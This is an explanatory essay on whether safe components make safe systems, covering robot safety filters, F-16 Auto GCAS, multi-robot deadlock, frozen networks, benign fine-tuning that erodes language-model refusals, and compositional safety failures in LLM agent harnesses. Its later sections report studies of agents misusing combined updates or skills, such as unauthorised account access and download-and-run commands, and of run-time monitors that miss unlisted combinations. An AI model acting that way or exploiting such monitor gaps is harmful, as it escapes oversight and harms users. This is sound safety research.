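For a robot travelling at 2 metres per second, with α set to 4 per second, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 1 | 0 (the robot may hold its speed) |
| 2.25 m | 0.5 | −0.5 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 | −1 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter applies the brakes gradually, whereas a Simplex switch would go straight to full braking. Hobbs and colleagues count this as an advantage, because repeated switching wears out machinery and unsettles passengers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* lists this repeated switching, called chattering, as a drawback of filters too, so filters may not always have the advantage in practice.

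Adding this filter to the braking robot does not make it safe if the filter acts only on obstacles the sensor has detected. If the robot is moving at 3 metres per second, h is already 5 − 9 = −4 when an obstacle comes into view. The formula then requires braking at about 3.7 metres per second squared, but the robot can manage only 1. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything but is no longer in a safe state.

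The designer can fix this by treating the edge of the sensor's view as a possible obstacle. In a clear corridor, d then stays at 2.5 metres because the edge moves forward with the robot, so h = 5 − v². The condition becomes u ≤ α(5 − v²)/2v. The limit on u falls to zero at 2.24 metres per second, so the robot goes no faster than that whatever the new layer commands. The braking guarantee still holds, but the robot loses the extra speed that the new layer was supposed to provide.

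These results assume that the robot moves as the equations describe. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) studies disturbances, such as an unexpected push, and gives conditions under which the system stays within a set somewhat larger than the intended one. A designer who knows how strong the disturbances can be should therefore leave a margin by making the intended set smaller.

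### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

F-16 fighters have carried a Simplex-style monitor since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up hard. If that path comes too close to the terrain, the system takes control and performs the manoeuvre.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

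Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it needs has failed. The pilot can interrupt a manoeuvre or switch the system off. Avoiding interference ranks so high because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make them do so. To find out how long the system could wait before acting, the developers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. They then chose to have the system act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

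One rescue shows that the design can work in service, but gives little indication of how often it would fail. The guarantee holds only when none of the listed exceptions applies. The system protected the unconscious student only because nobody had switched it off and the aircraft wasn't in one of the excluded situations.

Some swarms also use the method. The Robotarium, a robot testbed that researchers use remotely, runs a safety filter on its robots. The outdoor collision trials described earlier also relied on checks during operation.

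Monitors can conflict, just as telephone features do. An aircraft might have one monitor that keeps it from hitting the ground and another that keeps it out of forbidden airspace. Near a boundary, the manoeuvre that avoids a hill may take the aircraft into the forbidden area. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. A combined system looks for a manoeuvre that satisfies every monitor, but it costs far more and takes longer to develop. A modular system deals with the most urgent danger first, which makes it easier to add monitors but means the aircraft may break the less urgent rule. Each added monitor is a new layer, so the designer has to check whether it breaks the assumptions of the others.

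### Safe robots that block one another

*Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard overview of these filters, argued that safety had received much less attention in control theory than liveness, which is progress towards a goal. A filter reverses that priority by making safety a requirement and allowing progress only as far as safety permits.

A safety filter can make even a single machine get stuck. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies controllers that would reach their goal from any starting point without a filter, and analyses how adding one can make them settle somewhere else, circle for ever or drift away without limit.

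In groups, robots can also block one another. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) analyses robots that each head straight for a goal, with a decentralised filter adjusting their velocities. For any two robots a distance D apart, with a required separation of D_s, the safe set is defined by h = D² − D_s² ≥ 0. Each robot is responsible for half of the condition dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ plays the role of α, and picks the permitted velocity closest to the one it would otherwise choose.

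Two robots start far apart on a line, facing each other, and each has its goal beyond the other's starting point. Grover and colleagues proved that they always end in *deadlock*, meaning that they stop short of their goals and stay there. The robots go through three phases:

- Both drive freely towards their goals.
- One comes close enough for its filter to start slowing it, while the other continues.
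- Both filters act, and the robots creep towards the required separation without ever crossing it.

In the last phase h shrinks exactly as e^(−γt). If the required separation is 1 metre, γ is 1 per second and the robots start the phase 3 metres apart, five seconds later they are about 1.03 metres apart and each moves at little more than a centimetre per second. Making one robot more aggressive than the other doesn't help. Every velocity lies along the line between them, so the filters only slow the robots and never steer them sideways.

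Three identical robots stall in the same way when they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each heads for a goal on the opposite side. Both proofs require a symmetrical layout, which real robots never match perfectly, and a small push can free stalled robots. But Grover and colleagues also saw three real robots stall in the laboratory until a person intervened, and a push doesn't guarantee that the robots won't stall again. The number of arrangements in which robots can block each other also grows very fast with the size of the group. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that the difficulty of the analysis increases roughly exponentially.

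The robots are like the two people at the doorway. Each robot follows a correct safety rule, and together the rules prevent every collision, but no rule requires any robot to go first.

Some remedies break deadlocks after they occur. Grover and colleagues showed that deadlock occurs on the edge of the safe set, where the pull of each robot's goal balances the push from its neighbours. They used this to design a decentralised controller that provably breaks the deadlock and gets the robots to their goals. It worked for two and three robots in simulation and in experiments on small wheeled robots. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator that robots can use to determine when they need to resolve a deadlock, and combines this with collision avoidance and the original task in one controller.

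Other designs prevent the deadlock from forming. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) consider warehouse robots whose straight corridors cross. At most one robot may be inside a zone around the crossing. The zone's size depends on the robots' stopping distances, so it adjusts when they drive faster, which the frozen braking layer could not do. A table of numbers, the *yielding matrix*, records how strongly each robot should give way to each of the others. If one robot has precedence over all the rest, and every robot's ordinary controller would accelerate it from a standstill, then whenever all the robots are stationary, at least one will start to move.

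The matrix sets preferences, not a fixed order of crossing. In simulations, two robots started 30 metres from the crossing, and the one with precedence went first. Swapping the numbers in the matrix reversed the order. When the robot with precedence broke down 10 metres before the crossing, the other stopped giving way and went through.

These results have three limitations. The simulations involved only two robots, although the proof covers any number. The proof rules out a complete standstill but does not show that every robot eventually crosses. The controller is also centralised, with one computer collecting every robot's position and speed and calculating all the commands. Grover and colleagues cite 2007 work in which Duhaut and others found that robots cannot avoid deadlock without sharing some information about the overall situation. A swarm may not need a central computer to share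 that information, but it does need more than each robot's own view of its neighbours.

Precedence also can't help when the route is blocked. If the first robot breaks down inside the crossing, the second stops at the edge of the zone and waits. The robots don't collide, but the second makes no progress until somebody removes the first.

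## What freezing a trained neural network does and does not preserve

A neural network turns an input, such as a camera picture, into an output, such as a steering command, in stages called network layers. Each network layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called *weights*, combines the results and passes them on. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs suit a set of examples. (Network layers are not control layers like Brooks's.)

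Freezing a trained network fixes its mapping from input to output. If it steers left for a particular picture, it will steer left whenever it receives that picture, apart from any deliberate randomness and tiny rounding differences between computers. But as with any frozen component, its inputs and the effect of its outputs can still change. A new camera, a different building or a faster driving layer can alter the pictures, just as new prompts, memory or tools change what a fixed language model receives. The same steering command may also have a different effect on a heavier vehicle.

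This gap in Brooks's argument for freezing working layers is harder to close with a trained network than it was on Ariane 5. Engineers could have found the inertial software's limit by reading the code, but a trained network has no line of code that specifies the limits within which it works.

### How far a test record carries over

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a trained component encounters in use and those it was trained and tested on. If a frozen network fails with probability ε per step in testing, and the shift makes no situation more than κ (kappa) times as likely as it was in testing, then the network fails with probability at most κε per step after the shift.

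To derive this, let p(s) be the probability of situation s in testing, q(s) its probability in the new conditions, and f(s) the chance that the network fails in it. Freezing keeps f the same, as long as the rest of the system uses the outputs as before. Since q(s) is never more than κp(s),

Σ q(s) f(s) ≤ κ Σ p(s) f(s) = κε.

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and κ = 50, the bound is 0.005, or one failure in 200 steps. If failures at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is at most

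1 − (1 − 0.005)^1000 ≈ 99.3%,

compared with 9.5% in the test conditions. Real failures often come in runs, because a robot that misreads one picture will probably misread the next. The expected number of failures, at most 5 instead of 0.1, doesn't depend on independence, but runs of failures would concentrate them in fewer trips.

The failure rate reaches the bound when the situations that become more common are the ones the network handles badly. Suppose a delivery robot fails only when low sun shines into its camera, which happened in one test step in 10,000. If its owner moves it to a glass-walled building where this happens in one step in 200, the robot fails 50 times as often. To keep the rate at 10⁻⁴ after the move, the designer would need a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ in testing. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure would take 1.5 million independent test steps without a failure.

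Testing gives no bound for situations that never occur in the tests, because no value of κ is large enough when p(s) is zero and q(s) is not. If these untested situations make up a share u of the new situations, the failure rate can only be bounded by κε + u. If u is 2%, the limit in the example rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, and most of it comes from the untested situations.

### Robot soccer players that learn in layers

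A designer can cause a distribution shift simply by adding a component. Researchers who train soccer-playing robots encountered this early, because their method, *layered learning*, originally followed the same pattern as Brooks's. They trained a simple skill, froze it, and used it while training the next. MacAlpine and Stone (2018), in *Overlapping Layered Learning*, distinguish three versions:

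- *Sequential* learning freezes each skill before the next one starts.
- *Concurrent* learning leaves the earlier skill open, so that both continue to change.
- *Overlapping* learning reopens only part of an earlier skill, usually the part that affects how it joins up with another.

Freezing a trained network makes further learning easier because there are fewer weights to adjust, but it may rule out the best combination of skills. Unfreezing all the weights allows combinations that freezing would rule out, but makes learning harder.

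MacAlpine and Stone's team used overlapping learning to train simulated humanoid robots for the 2014 RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition. The robots learned 19 behaviours for standing up, walking and kicking. Training adjusted over 500 parameters in 705,000 trials and took about five days on a computer cluster. The parameters were joint angles and stride settings rather than neural network weights, but designers must still decide when to stop changing them. The team won the championship, scoring 52 goals and conceding none in 15 games.

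That score doesn't show how much reopening contributed, because no otherwise identical team with frozen skills took part. Later games didn't test this either. When the researchers disabled kicking and a trick kick-off, the team's average winning margin over its own 2013 version fell from 1.5 goals to 0.8. That drop measures how much those skills helped, not how much the way the robots learned them did.

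One experiment trained a robot to walk up to a ball, stop and kick it quickly. Sequential learning froze the walk and then trained the whole kick. Concurrent learning trained both at once. Overlapping learning trained the walk and the kick separately, then relearned only the two numbers that set where the robot should stop relative to the ball. The overlapping version performed best on average over five runs. Its last step left the walk and the kicking motion unchanged, so the result supports freezing nearly everything as much as it supports retraining the join between the two. The versions also differed in the order of training, so the retraining may not explain the whole difference.

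Whiteson and Stone (2003), in *Concurrent Layered Learning*, isolated the effect of letting a trained network keep learning instead of freezing it. In their game, three simulated robots pass a ball while an opponent tries to take it. A small neural network, with six inputs and two neurons between input and output, estimates whether a pass to a given teammate would succeed. A second network moves players without the ball into open space. The researchers had to train the pass evaluator before the second skill existed, so its practice teammates simply ran for the ball. They then froze the evaluator in one version and let it keep learning alongside the new skill in the other.

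The reopened version did significantly better. Averaged over seven runs, its teams completed more passes from the third round of training onwards. Whiteson and Stone suspected that they had designed the practice badly. They tried teammates who stood still until someone passed to them, which they expected to be closer to the real game, but the gap widened. Training the skills in the opposite order would not have helped, because players cannot learn where to stand without a passer.

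Even training both networks together from scratch beat freezing, though starting with the trained evaluator and letting it keep learning gave the best results. *Evolving Keepaway Players* describes another version of the game, in which training everything together did best. With simpler skills, Whiteson and Stone had obtained equally good results by redesigning the practice, retraining the skill and freezing it again, so they did not conclude that designers should always let old parts keep learning. Freezing hurt performance most when they could not make the practice resemble the final use.

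MacAlpine and Stone's example of standing up shows the same problem between two skills in one robot. The robot learned to stand up first, because otherwise every walking trial would have ended at the first fall. This training rewarded it only for getting up quickly. It then learned to walk so well that it almost never fell, so it had little practice at walking immediately after standing up. When it did fall later, it got up as quickly as before but was unstable if it started walking at once. The researchers retrained the standing skill by making the robot walk in various directions as soon as it was up and penalising any fall. The original skill had always passed its own test, but that test didn't check whether the robot was stable enough to start walking, which mattered only once it could walk.

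### What freezing protects

The strongest reason to freeze a network is *catastrophic forgetting*. Training on a new task changes weights that an old task relied on, and nothing in ordinary training restores them. *Evolution of the layers in a subsumption architecture robot controller* (Togelius, 2003) describes this in a simulated robot that had to drive towards whichever of two lights a signal selected. A single network learned the task in 100 rounds of training. Togelius then added obstacles and trained it for another 100 rounds. Performance fell to that of a randomly wired network. The robot never learned to avoid obstacles, and it also became worse at finding the light.

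Togelius next froze a light-seeking network and trained a second network that could take control of the wheels near an obstacle. The training succeeded within about five rounds. Obstacle avoidance took much longer to appear when the light-seeking network kept changing too, probably because improvements in one network coincided with damage to the other. Finally, Togelius connected the finished networks to one another and let training alter all of them. A further 100 rounds brought no improvement, so freezing had apparently not limited performance in this case.

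These results come from one simple simulated task, and the single network had fewer neurons than the separate networks combined. The robot never became good at avoiding obstacles and often jerked back and forth in front of one. Still, the results suggest that freezing a network does little harm when its task stays the same. Finding a light was the same task with or without the second network, whereas the soccer robots' pass evaluator had to assess teammates whose behaviour had changed.

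*Progressive neural networks*, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, avoid forgetting earlier tasks by giving each new task its own column of network layers. The new column receives the older columns' outputs but cannot change their weights. MacAlpine and Stone point out that the method suits tasks that a robot performs separately, rather than skills that must transition smoothly from one to the next.

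Freezing also keeps old test results valid. If a designer records a frozen network's answers to 10,000 test inputs, those answers still describe the network even if the rest of the system changes. After further training, any of them may be wrong, so the designer has to run all 10,000 again. *Dejavu* (2025) uses this to argue for keeping a large robot-control network frozen, because once its weights drift, it is hard to guarantee the same behaviour on different robots. The system instead trains a small module that adds a correction to each action the frozen network outputs. The old tests still describe those outputs, but the robot carries out the corrected actions, which the tests did not cover.

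### Pretrained models inside robot policies

Many recent robots run on a *vision-language-action model*. Developers start with a vision-language model, already trained on large numbers of pictures and texts from the web, and attach a smaller network called an *action expert* that produces the movements. They hope the robot will inherit the larger model's ability to recognise objects and follow instructions.

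The action expert starts with random weights. Training works backwards from its errors to calculate the *gradients* that determine how each weight should change. If these gradients reach the vision-language model, they change its weights too. Developers can therefore freeze the vision-language model completely, let the gradients through, or block them while training that model in some other way.

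*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested complete freezing on real robots at the company Physical Intelligence. The frozen version kept all its old abilities but scored 0% at folding shirts. The paper's explanation is that the original model had never learned from robot data, so its internal description of a scene lacked information that precise movement requires.

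Letting the gradients through caused a different problem. A robot with an earlier model called π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of rubbish instead. Driess and colleagues attribute such mistakes to interference from the untrained action expert. Their remedy, *knowledge insulation*, blocks the expert's gradients but trains the vision-language model to predict the same movements as a sequence of symbols, called action tokens. *FineART* (2026) explains that the blocking changes only which weights the expert's errors can alter, not what the model computes from a given set of weights. Insulation differs from freezing because training on action tokens continues to change the vision-language model.

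The insulated model followed instructions better and did best overall in the real-robot tests. On table clearing, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. But when the researchers also kept training the model on ordinary pictures and text, it followed instructions well even without insulation. *LabVLA* (2026), which describes a robot for scientific laboratories, also reports that knowledge of language and unusual instruments drifted without insulation.

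In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (November 2026), Hancock, Li and colleagues separately varied whether the vision-language model learned from action tokens and whether it received the action expert's gradients. Earlier work had combined these two choices. The experiments covered simulated driving and two families of robot-arm model, π0.5 and MolmoAct2. In every version, the vision-language model also continued to learn from pictures and text.

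| What taught the vision-language model about actions | Driving: average progress along route | π0.5: progress on tasks | MolmoAct2: progress on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42.5% | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Action tokens only (insulation) | 60.0% | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Expert's gradients only | 60.1% | 32.9% | 36.5% |
| Both | 70.3% | 30.7% | 24.3% |

Protecting the model from all information about actions gave the worst results. This agrees with Driess and colleagues, who wrote that blocking the gradients makes sense only if the model learns about actions in another way. But insulation did worse than letting the gradients through in all three columns, which contradicts the usual reason for recommending it. The advantage in driving disappeared when the researchers trained the vision-language model first and added the expert later. With action tokens, progress was then 64.8% with insulation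 and 64.6% without. Hancock and colleagues conclude that the decision to use insulation should depend on the rest of the training and that insulation should not be a default.

When the researchers trained one part before the other and used action tokens, letting the gradients through led to more collisions for which the car was at fault, even where it travelled as far or further. They trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and all the trials of complete driving and arm movements took place in simulation. The comparison gives designers good reason to test insulation against the alternative, but it doesn't overturn results from real robots.

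Freezing works better when the new task can influence the frozen part through a suitable connection. *Freeze, Share, Shrink* (2025) reverses the usual arrangement by freezing the network that produces movements and training only the part that tells it about the task. One frozen network shared across all tasks performed as well as networks trained normally for each task, provided the task information rescaled and shifted its internal signals. When the information entered through *attention*, in which a network uses its own weights to select what to read, freezing those weights made performance collapse. A frozen component can support only additions that its existing connections allow, just as Brooks's level 2 needed the busy signal from level 0.

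Developers can also preserve old abilities without freezing the model. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes movements in ordinary words, so that the robot data resembles the model's earlier training data, and trains only a small set of added weights. In over 800 trials with real robots, the model kept its core abilities and could follow instructions in several languages. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) instead combines the weights of the original and retrained models to recover abilities lost in retraining. Forgetting may be less severe than these remedies imply, judging by the title of *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026).

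### Freezing the weights behind safe behaviour

Language-model developers face a similar choice when a customer wants to *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on, say, legal documents. The developer has already trained the model to refuse harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) notes that fine-tuning can weaken this safe behaviour even when the new data contains nothing harmful, and compares the loss to catastrophic forgetting. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) warns that the loss can go unnoticed, because the usual measures of performance may stay stable while the model becomes less safe.

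One way to keep a model safe during further training is to find the weights responsible for safe behaviour and freeze them. According to *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), several groups have done this and kept the model's basic safety, but it limited how well the model adapted to the new task. Freezing helps but doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, because the frozen weights still receive signals from weights that training has changed.

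Suppose a model's final layers make it refuse a request whenever a signal from earlier layers exceeds 1. A certain harmful request produces a signal of 1.2, so the model refuses it. The final layers are then frozen, and fine-tuning on legal documents changes the earlier ones. The same request now produces a signal of 0.9, so the model answers it, even though the final layers apply the same rule with the same weights. Real models have no single number like this, but the layout is realistic. In a model with 30 layers, *AlignGuard-LoRA* places most of the changes important for safety in layers 25 to 30 and most of those for a new task in layers 12 to 20. Freezing layers 25 to 30 would still let fine-tuning change the inputs they receive.

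The reverse can also happen, where information remains in the network but loses its effect on behaviour. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple weighted sum of a model's internal signals can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones after refusals have become less reliable. A developer who checked only whether the model still distinguished the two kinds of request would miss the change in refusals.

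It may also be impossible to isolate the weights that produce safe behaviour. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), another analysis of this fragility, cites *Safety subspaces are not distinct*, a 2025 case study by Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues. If the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour also produce useful behaviour, freezing them will limit how well the model learns the new task, and leaving them trainable will put safety at risk. This would explain the trade-off that *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* describes.

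*Unforgotten Safety* found that methods designed to prevent forgetting preserved safe behaviour, and that one of them, DER, gave the best balance between safety and usefulness. DER stores some earlier examples with the model's original outputs, and penalises the model during fine-tuning if its outputs on those examples change. This protects behaviour directly while letting the weights change. But DER compares outputs only on the stored examples, so the developer still has to test how the adapted model responds to other requests.

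### What "proven" can mean for a network

Brooks called for thorough debugging before freezing, but a network may have more possible inputs than anyone could test. A neural-network verifier can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Given a network, a range of inputs and a required property of the outputs, it tries to prove that the property holds throughout the range or to find an input that violates it. The range and the property form a contract for the network, with the range as its assumption and the property as its guarantee.

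The basic method passes ranges of input values through the network. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y, and the robot brakes if the result is above 1. If x is between 0.9 and 1.1 and y is between 0.4 and 0.6, the result must lie between 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. The robot therefore brakes for every pair of values in those ranges, so there is no need to test them individually.

In larger networks the ranges become too wide. If two neurons always produce equal values between 1.2 and 1.8, their difference is always zero, but a calculation that uses only the ranges gives −0.6 to 0.6. Verifiers narrow the ranges by tracking how the values depend on the inputs. They also split the problem into cases. A common type of neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. If the ranges show that 30 such neurons could have either negative or positive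 inputs, there are 2^30, or over a billion, combinations of cases. Good verifiers can discard many combinations together, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of these neurons, the same kind of growth that limits the checking of swarms.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading tools compete. Each question has a time limit, and the questions about one set of networks may take at most six hours in total. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing. The winner in July 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines tracking ranges with splitting into cases.

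The competition's networks vary widely in size, and successful proofs about them vary in how much they cover. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another, are among the smallest, with only 300 neurons between input and output. Verifiers can check properties that cover a broad set of flying conditions, such as a limit on the network's score for "no action needed" whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, is among the largest. Verifiers typically check whether small changes to the pixels of one particular photograph could alter its label. A proof that they cannot does not cover a different photograph of the same object.

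A proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Two programs running the same frozen weights can produce slightly different outputs because they add the numbers in a different order. Ladner and colleagues therefore specified the exact software for judging whether an input really violates a property, and they acknowledge that cases very close to the limit could still change depending on how the calculation is done. A designer who needs a braking signal above 1 would do better to prove that it stays above 1.01.

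Unlike a test record, a proof about a frozen network holds for every input in the stated range, however often that input occurs, so κ no longer matters inside the range. The proof remains valid when the designer adds other components, but further training invalidates it. Inputs outside the range remain a danger, though a run-time monitor can detect them if the range consists of simple limits on speed or distance. The proof covers only the network's output, so it does not guarantee that the brakes can stop the robot in time.

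Large language models are beyond this kind of guarantee for now. Driess and colleagues report that the most powerful vision-language models have tens or hundreds of billions of weights, roughly a hundred to a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Even with a faster verifier, developers would need a formula for "harmful request" or "safe answer", which nobody has. A developer can prove that a language model's output stays the same under some precisely defined change to its input, but can only test whether the model behaves safely in general, and the test results carry over only as far as new requests resemble the tested ones.

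## Whether safe parts make a safe whole in systems of language-model agents

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Developers make it into an *agent*, which can carry out tasks, by giving it a *harness*: prompts that instruct it, a memory of earlier work, reusable procedures called skills, and tools such as web search or a payment system. Some recent agents also rewrite parts of their own harness as they gain experience, so the harness can change every day while the model's weights stay fixed. A developer who tests each change before accepting it comes close to Brooks's method of keeping what works and adding to it.

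Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, tested whether changes that are each safe alone stay safe together. They kept the model, Qwen3-32B, fixed and used existing automatic methods to generate updates to its memory, prompts, skills and tools. None of the updates was designed to cause harm, but some combinations produced *compositional failures*, unsafe behaviour that appears only when individually safe parts act together.

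### Two harmless updates that are unsafe together

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with bank accounts. An agent lets people in an authorised group use the accounts it has on record. One update adds Bob to the group in the agent's prompt, and another adds an account called BoA to its memory. Neither update alone lets Bob use BoA, but the two together do. A reviewer who read either update alone would find nothing wrong with it, just as engineers found nothing wrong with call waiting or call forwarding separately.

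To look for real cases, the researchers gave an agent the same request in four set-ups: with the original harness, with one update, with the other update, and with both. They counted a case as eligible only if the agent behaved safely in the first three set-ups and could still do its task with each update alone. If the agent then did something unsafe with both updates, they inspected its tool calls and their effects for evidence that the combination caused it. They needed this evidence because a model that misbehaved at random in 1.5% of runs would usually pass the first three tests and then fail the fourth 1.5% of the time.

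They also tested updates in threes. This takes eight set-ups: the original harness, each update alone, each pair, and all three together. A case was eligible only if the first seven were safe. Suppose Bob can take money from BoA only if the agent has a payment tool, Bob's authorisation and the account record. Any two of these are harmless together, so testing every pair would miss the danger.

| Collection of test tasks | Failures among eligible pairs | Failures among eligible triples |
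|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | too few to test |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

These rates are weak evidence of how often agents will fail in everyday use, and Zhang and colleagues did not intend them as such estimates. The AgentDojo cases all come from 60 versions of one request, to calculate a refund, and from ten pairs of updates that all include the same new tool. The 22 failures may therefore have very few separate causes. Two failures in 11 cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. But a developer who accepts updates one at a time assumes that changes which are safe separately are always safe together, and a few clear failures are enough to refute that.

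### The cost of checking every combination

A developer could test every combination of components before accepting an update. Suppose the harness has three types of component, such as memory, prompts and tools, with n items of each type. If each combination has at most one item of each type, there are 3n² pairs and n³ triples. That makes 1,300 combinations when n is 10 and 1,030,000 when n is 100. Each new item adds n² + 2n more, which is 10,200 when n is 100.

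This growth is much slower than the state explosion in robot swarms, but every check requires running an agent, and the result depends on the request. The count also leaves out combinations of items of the same type. Zhang and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which harmless memories weakened an agent's safety when the agent used them together. If any group of items might interact, 30 items give more than a billion groups to check.

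Tests before release have another weakness. Two items can sit in the harness for months before a request makes the agent use both. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a run-time monitor, which works as follows:

- It keeps a list of groups of items that might interact. When the harness changes, it looks at items connected with the change and proposes new groups, and a smaller language model discards the implausible ones.
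- While the agent works, the monitor records which items play a part in the current decision.
- Once every item in a listed group is active, the monitor checks the agent's next action and blocks it if it is unsafe.

With the monitor running, 2 of the 157 AgentDojo cases still failed, as did 1 of the 1,243 cases and none of the 11 in the other two sets, so the failure rate was at most 1.27% in any set. The monitor checked between 20% and 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds to each task. Checking every action added 81 to 140 seconds, and one failure still occurred.

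The monitor judged actions by the test collections' own definitions of unsafe behaviour. In most real deployments, a developer would have to write such a definition, which is as hard as listing the assumptions in a contract. The monitor also cannot catch a combination missing from its list. When the researchers made it search less widely for possible combinations, AgentDojo failures rose from two to four.

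### A proof with three capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole. The proof describes a system by its capabilities and by rules of the form "a system that can do all of these things can also do that". It needs only three capabilities. Call them u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and let there be one rule:

u₁ and u₂ together give f.

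Two agents can together cause a harm that neither could cause alone. For example, if one agent can read private files but has no Internet access, and another can send data over the Internet but can't read the files, they can leak the files only by working together.

The proof consists of this one counterexample. Spera also explains that safe parts can make an unsafe whole only when a rule requires several capabilities at once. If every rule required just one, the combined system could reach only what at least one of its parts could already reach alone, so safe parts would always make a safe whole. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied this kind of failure for decades.

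Despite the theorem, a program given a complete list of capabilities and rules can quickly check a particular combined system by working out everything that system can reach. The program starts with the capabilities the system has, applies every rule whose requirements they meet, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears.

Spera also claims that it is very hard in general (coNP-complete) to decide whether a dangerous set is *minimal*, meaning that removing any one capability would make it safe. That looks mistaken, because a program can remove each capability in turn and repeat the quick calculation. Listing all the minimal dangerous sets is harder, because there can be so many. If a forbidden act needs ten ingredients and the system could obtain each of them in either of two ways, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets. A more basic difficulty for language-model agents is that nobody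 has a complete list of what a model can do with a given set of tools.

The theorem also doesn't show how often safe parts combine badly. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Most such steps are harmless, so this figure doesn't measure how often tasks went wrong. In Spera's example of a travel agent, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check.

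### How often shared skills form a risky pair

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a better indication of how often safe parts combine unsafely. It examines skills that people share through ClawHub, a public registry. When a user installs several skills, the agent can usually combine what they allow. The researchers scanned 1,520 skills for eight capabilities, such as reading files and sending data, and drew up ten forbidden combinations. They set aside 869 skills that each matched a forbidden combination alone. The remaining 651 form 211,575 pairs, and the scanner flagged 47,075 of them (22%).

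Most of the scanner's matches were false alarms. It searches for telltale words and code, so it may attribute a capability to a skill whose description only mentions it. People reviewed a sample of 200 matches with help from two language models, and the results imply that about 18% of all matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). That corresponds to roughly 4% of all pairs, if different matches for the same pair tend to be right or wrong together. At that rate, a user who picked ten of the "safe" skills at random would have about two risky pairs on average, out of the 45 pairs that ten skills form.

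A risky pair of skills makes a harmful act possible, but the agent may not carry it out. Wang and colleagues gave three models real pairs of skills and asked them to download a program from the Internet and run it. In nine trials each, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands to do both every time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, and Claude Opus 4.7 issued the download command eight times but never tried to run the program.

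They then gave the same request to six models from other companies, varying only the installed skills. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair of skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with no skills, so the risky pair evidently did not make them comply. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose agents received ordinary requests and became unsafe only after two updates acted together. But it does mean that a count of risky pairs measures opportunities for failure, and that the number of actual failures depends heavily on the model and on what people ask it to do.

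### Agents that agree without a leader

A system with many agents has another source of surprises, because agents read each other's output. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with a naming game. Each step paired two agents at random from a group of 24, and each agent chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent had a record of its last five games. Its prompt did not mention a group, and no agent earned points for helping the whole group agree.

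Every group settled on a single letter anyway, and with three of the four language models tested it did so by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Like the thermometers that average their readings, these agents produced a global result from a local rule. A simple mathematical model of the game predicted the course of events well, except for which letter would win. It gave all ten letters an equal chance, but the agents settled on some letters far more often than others.

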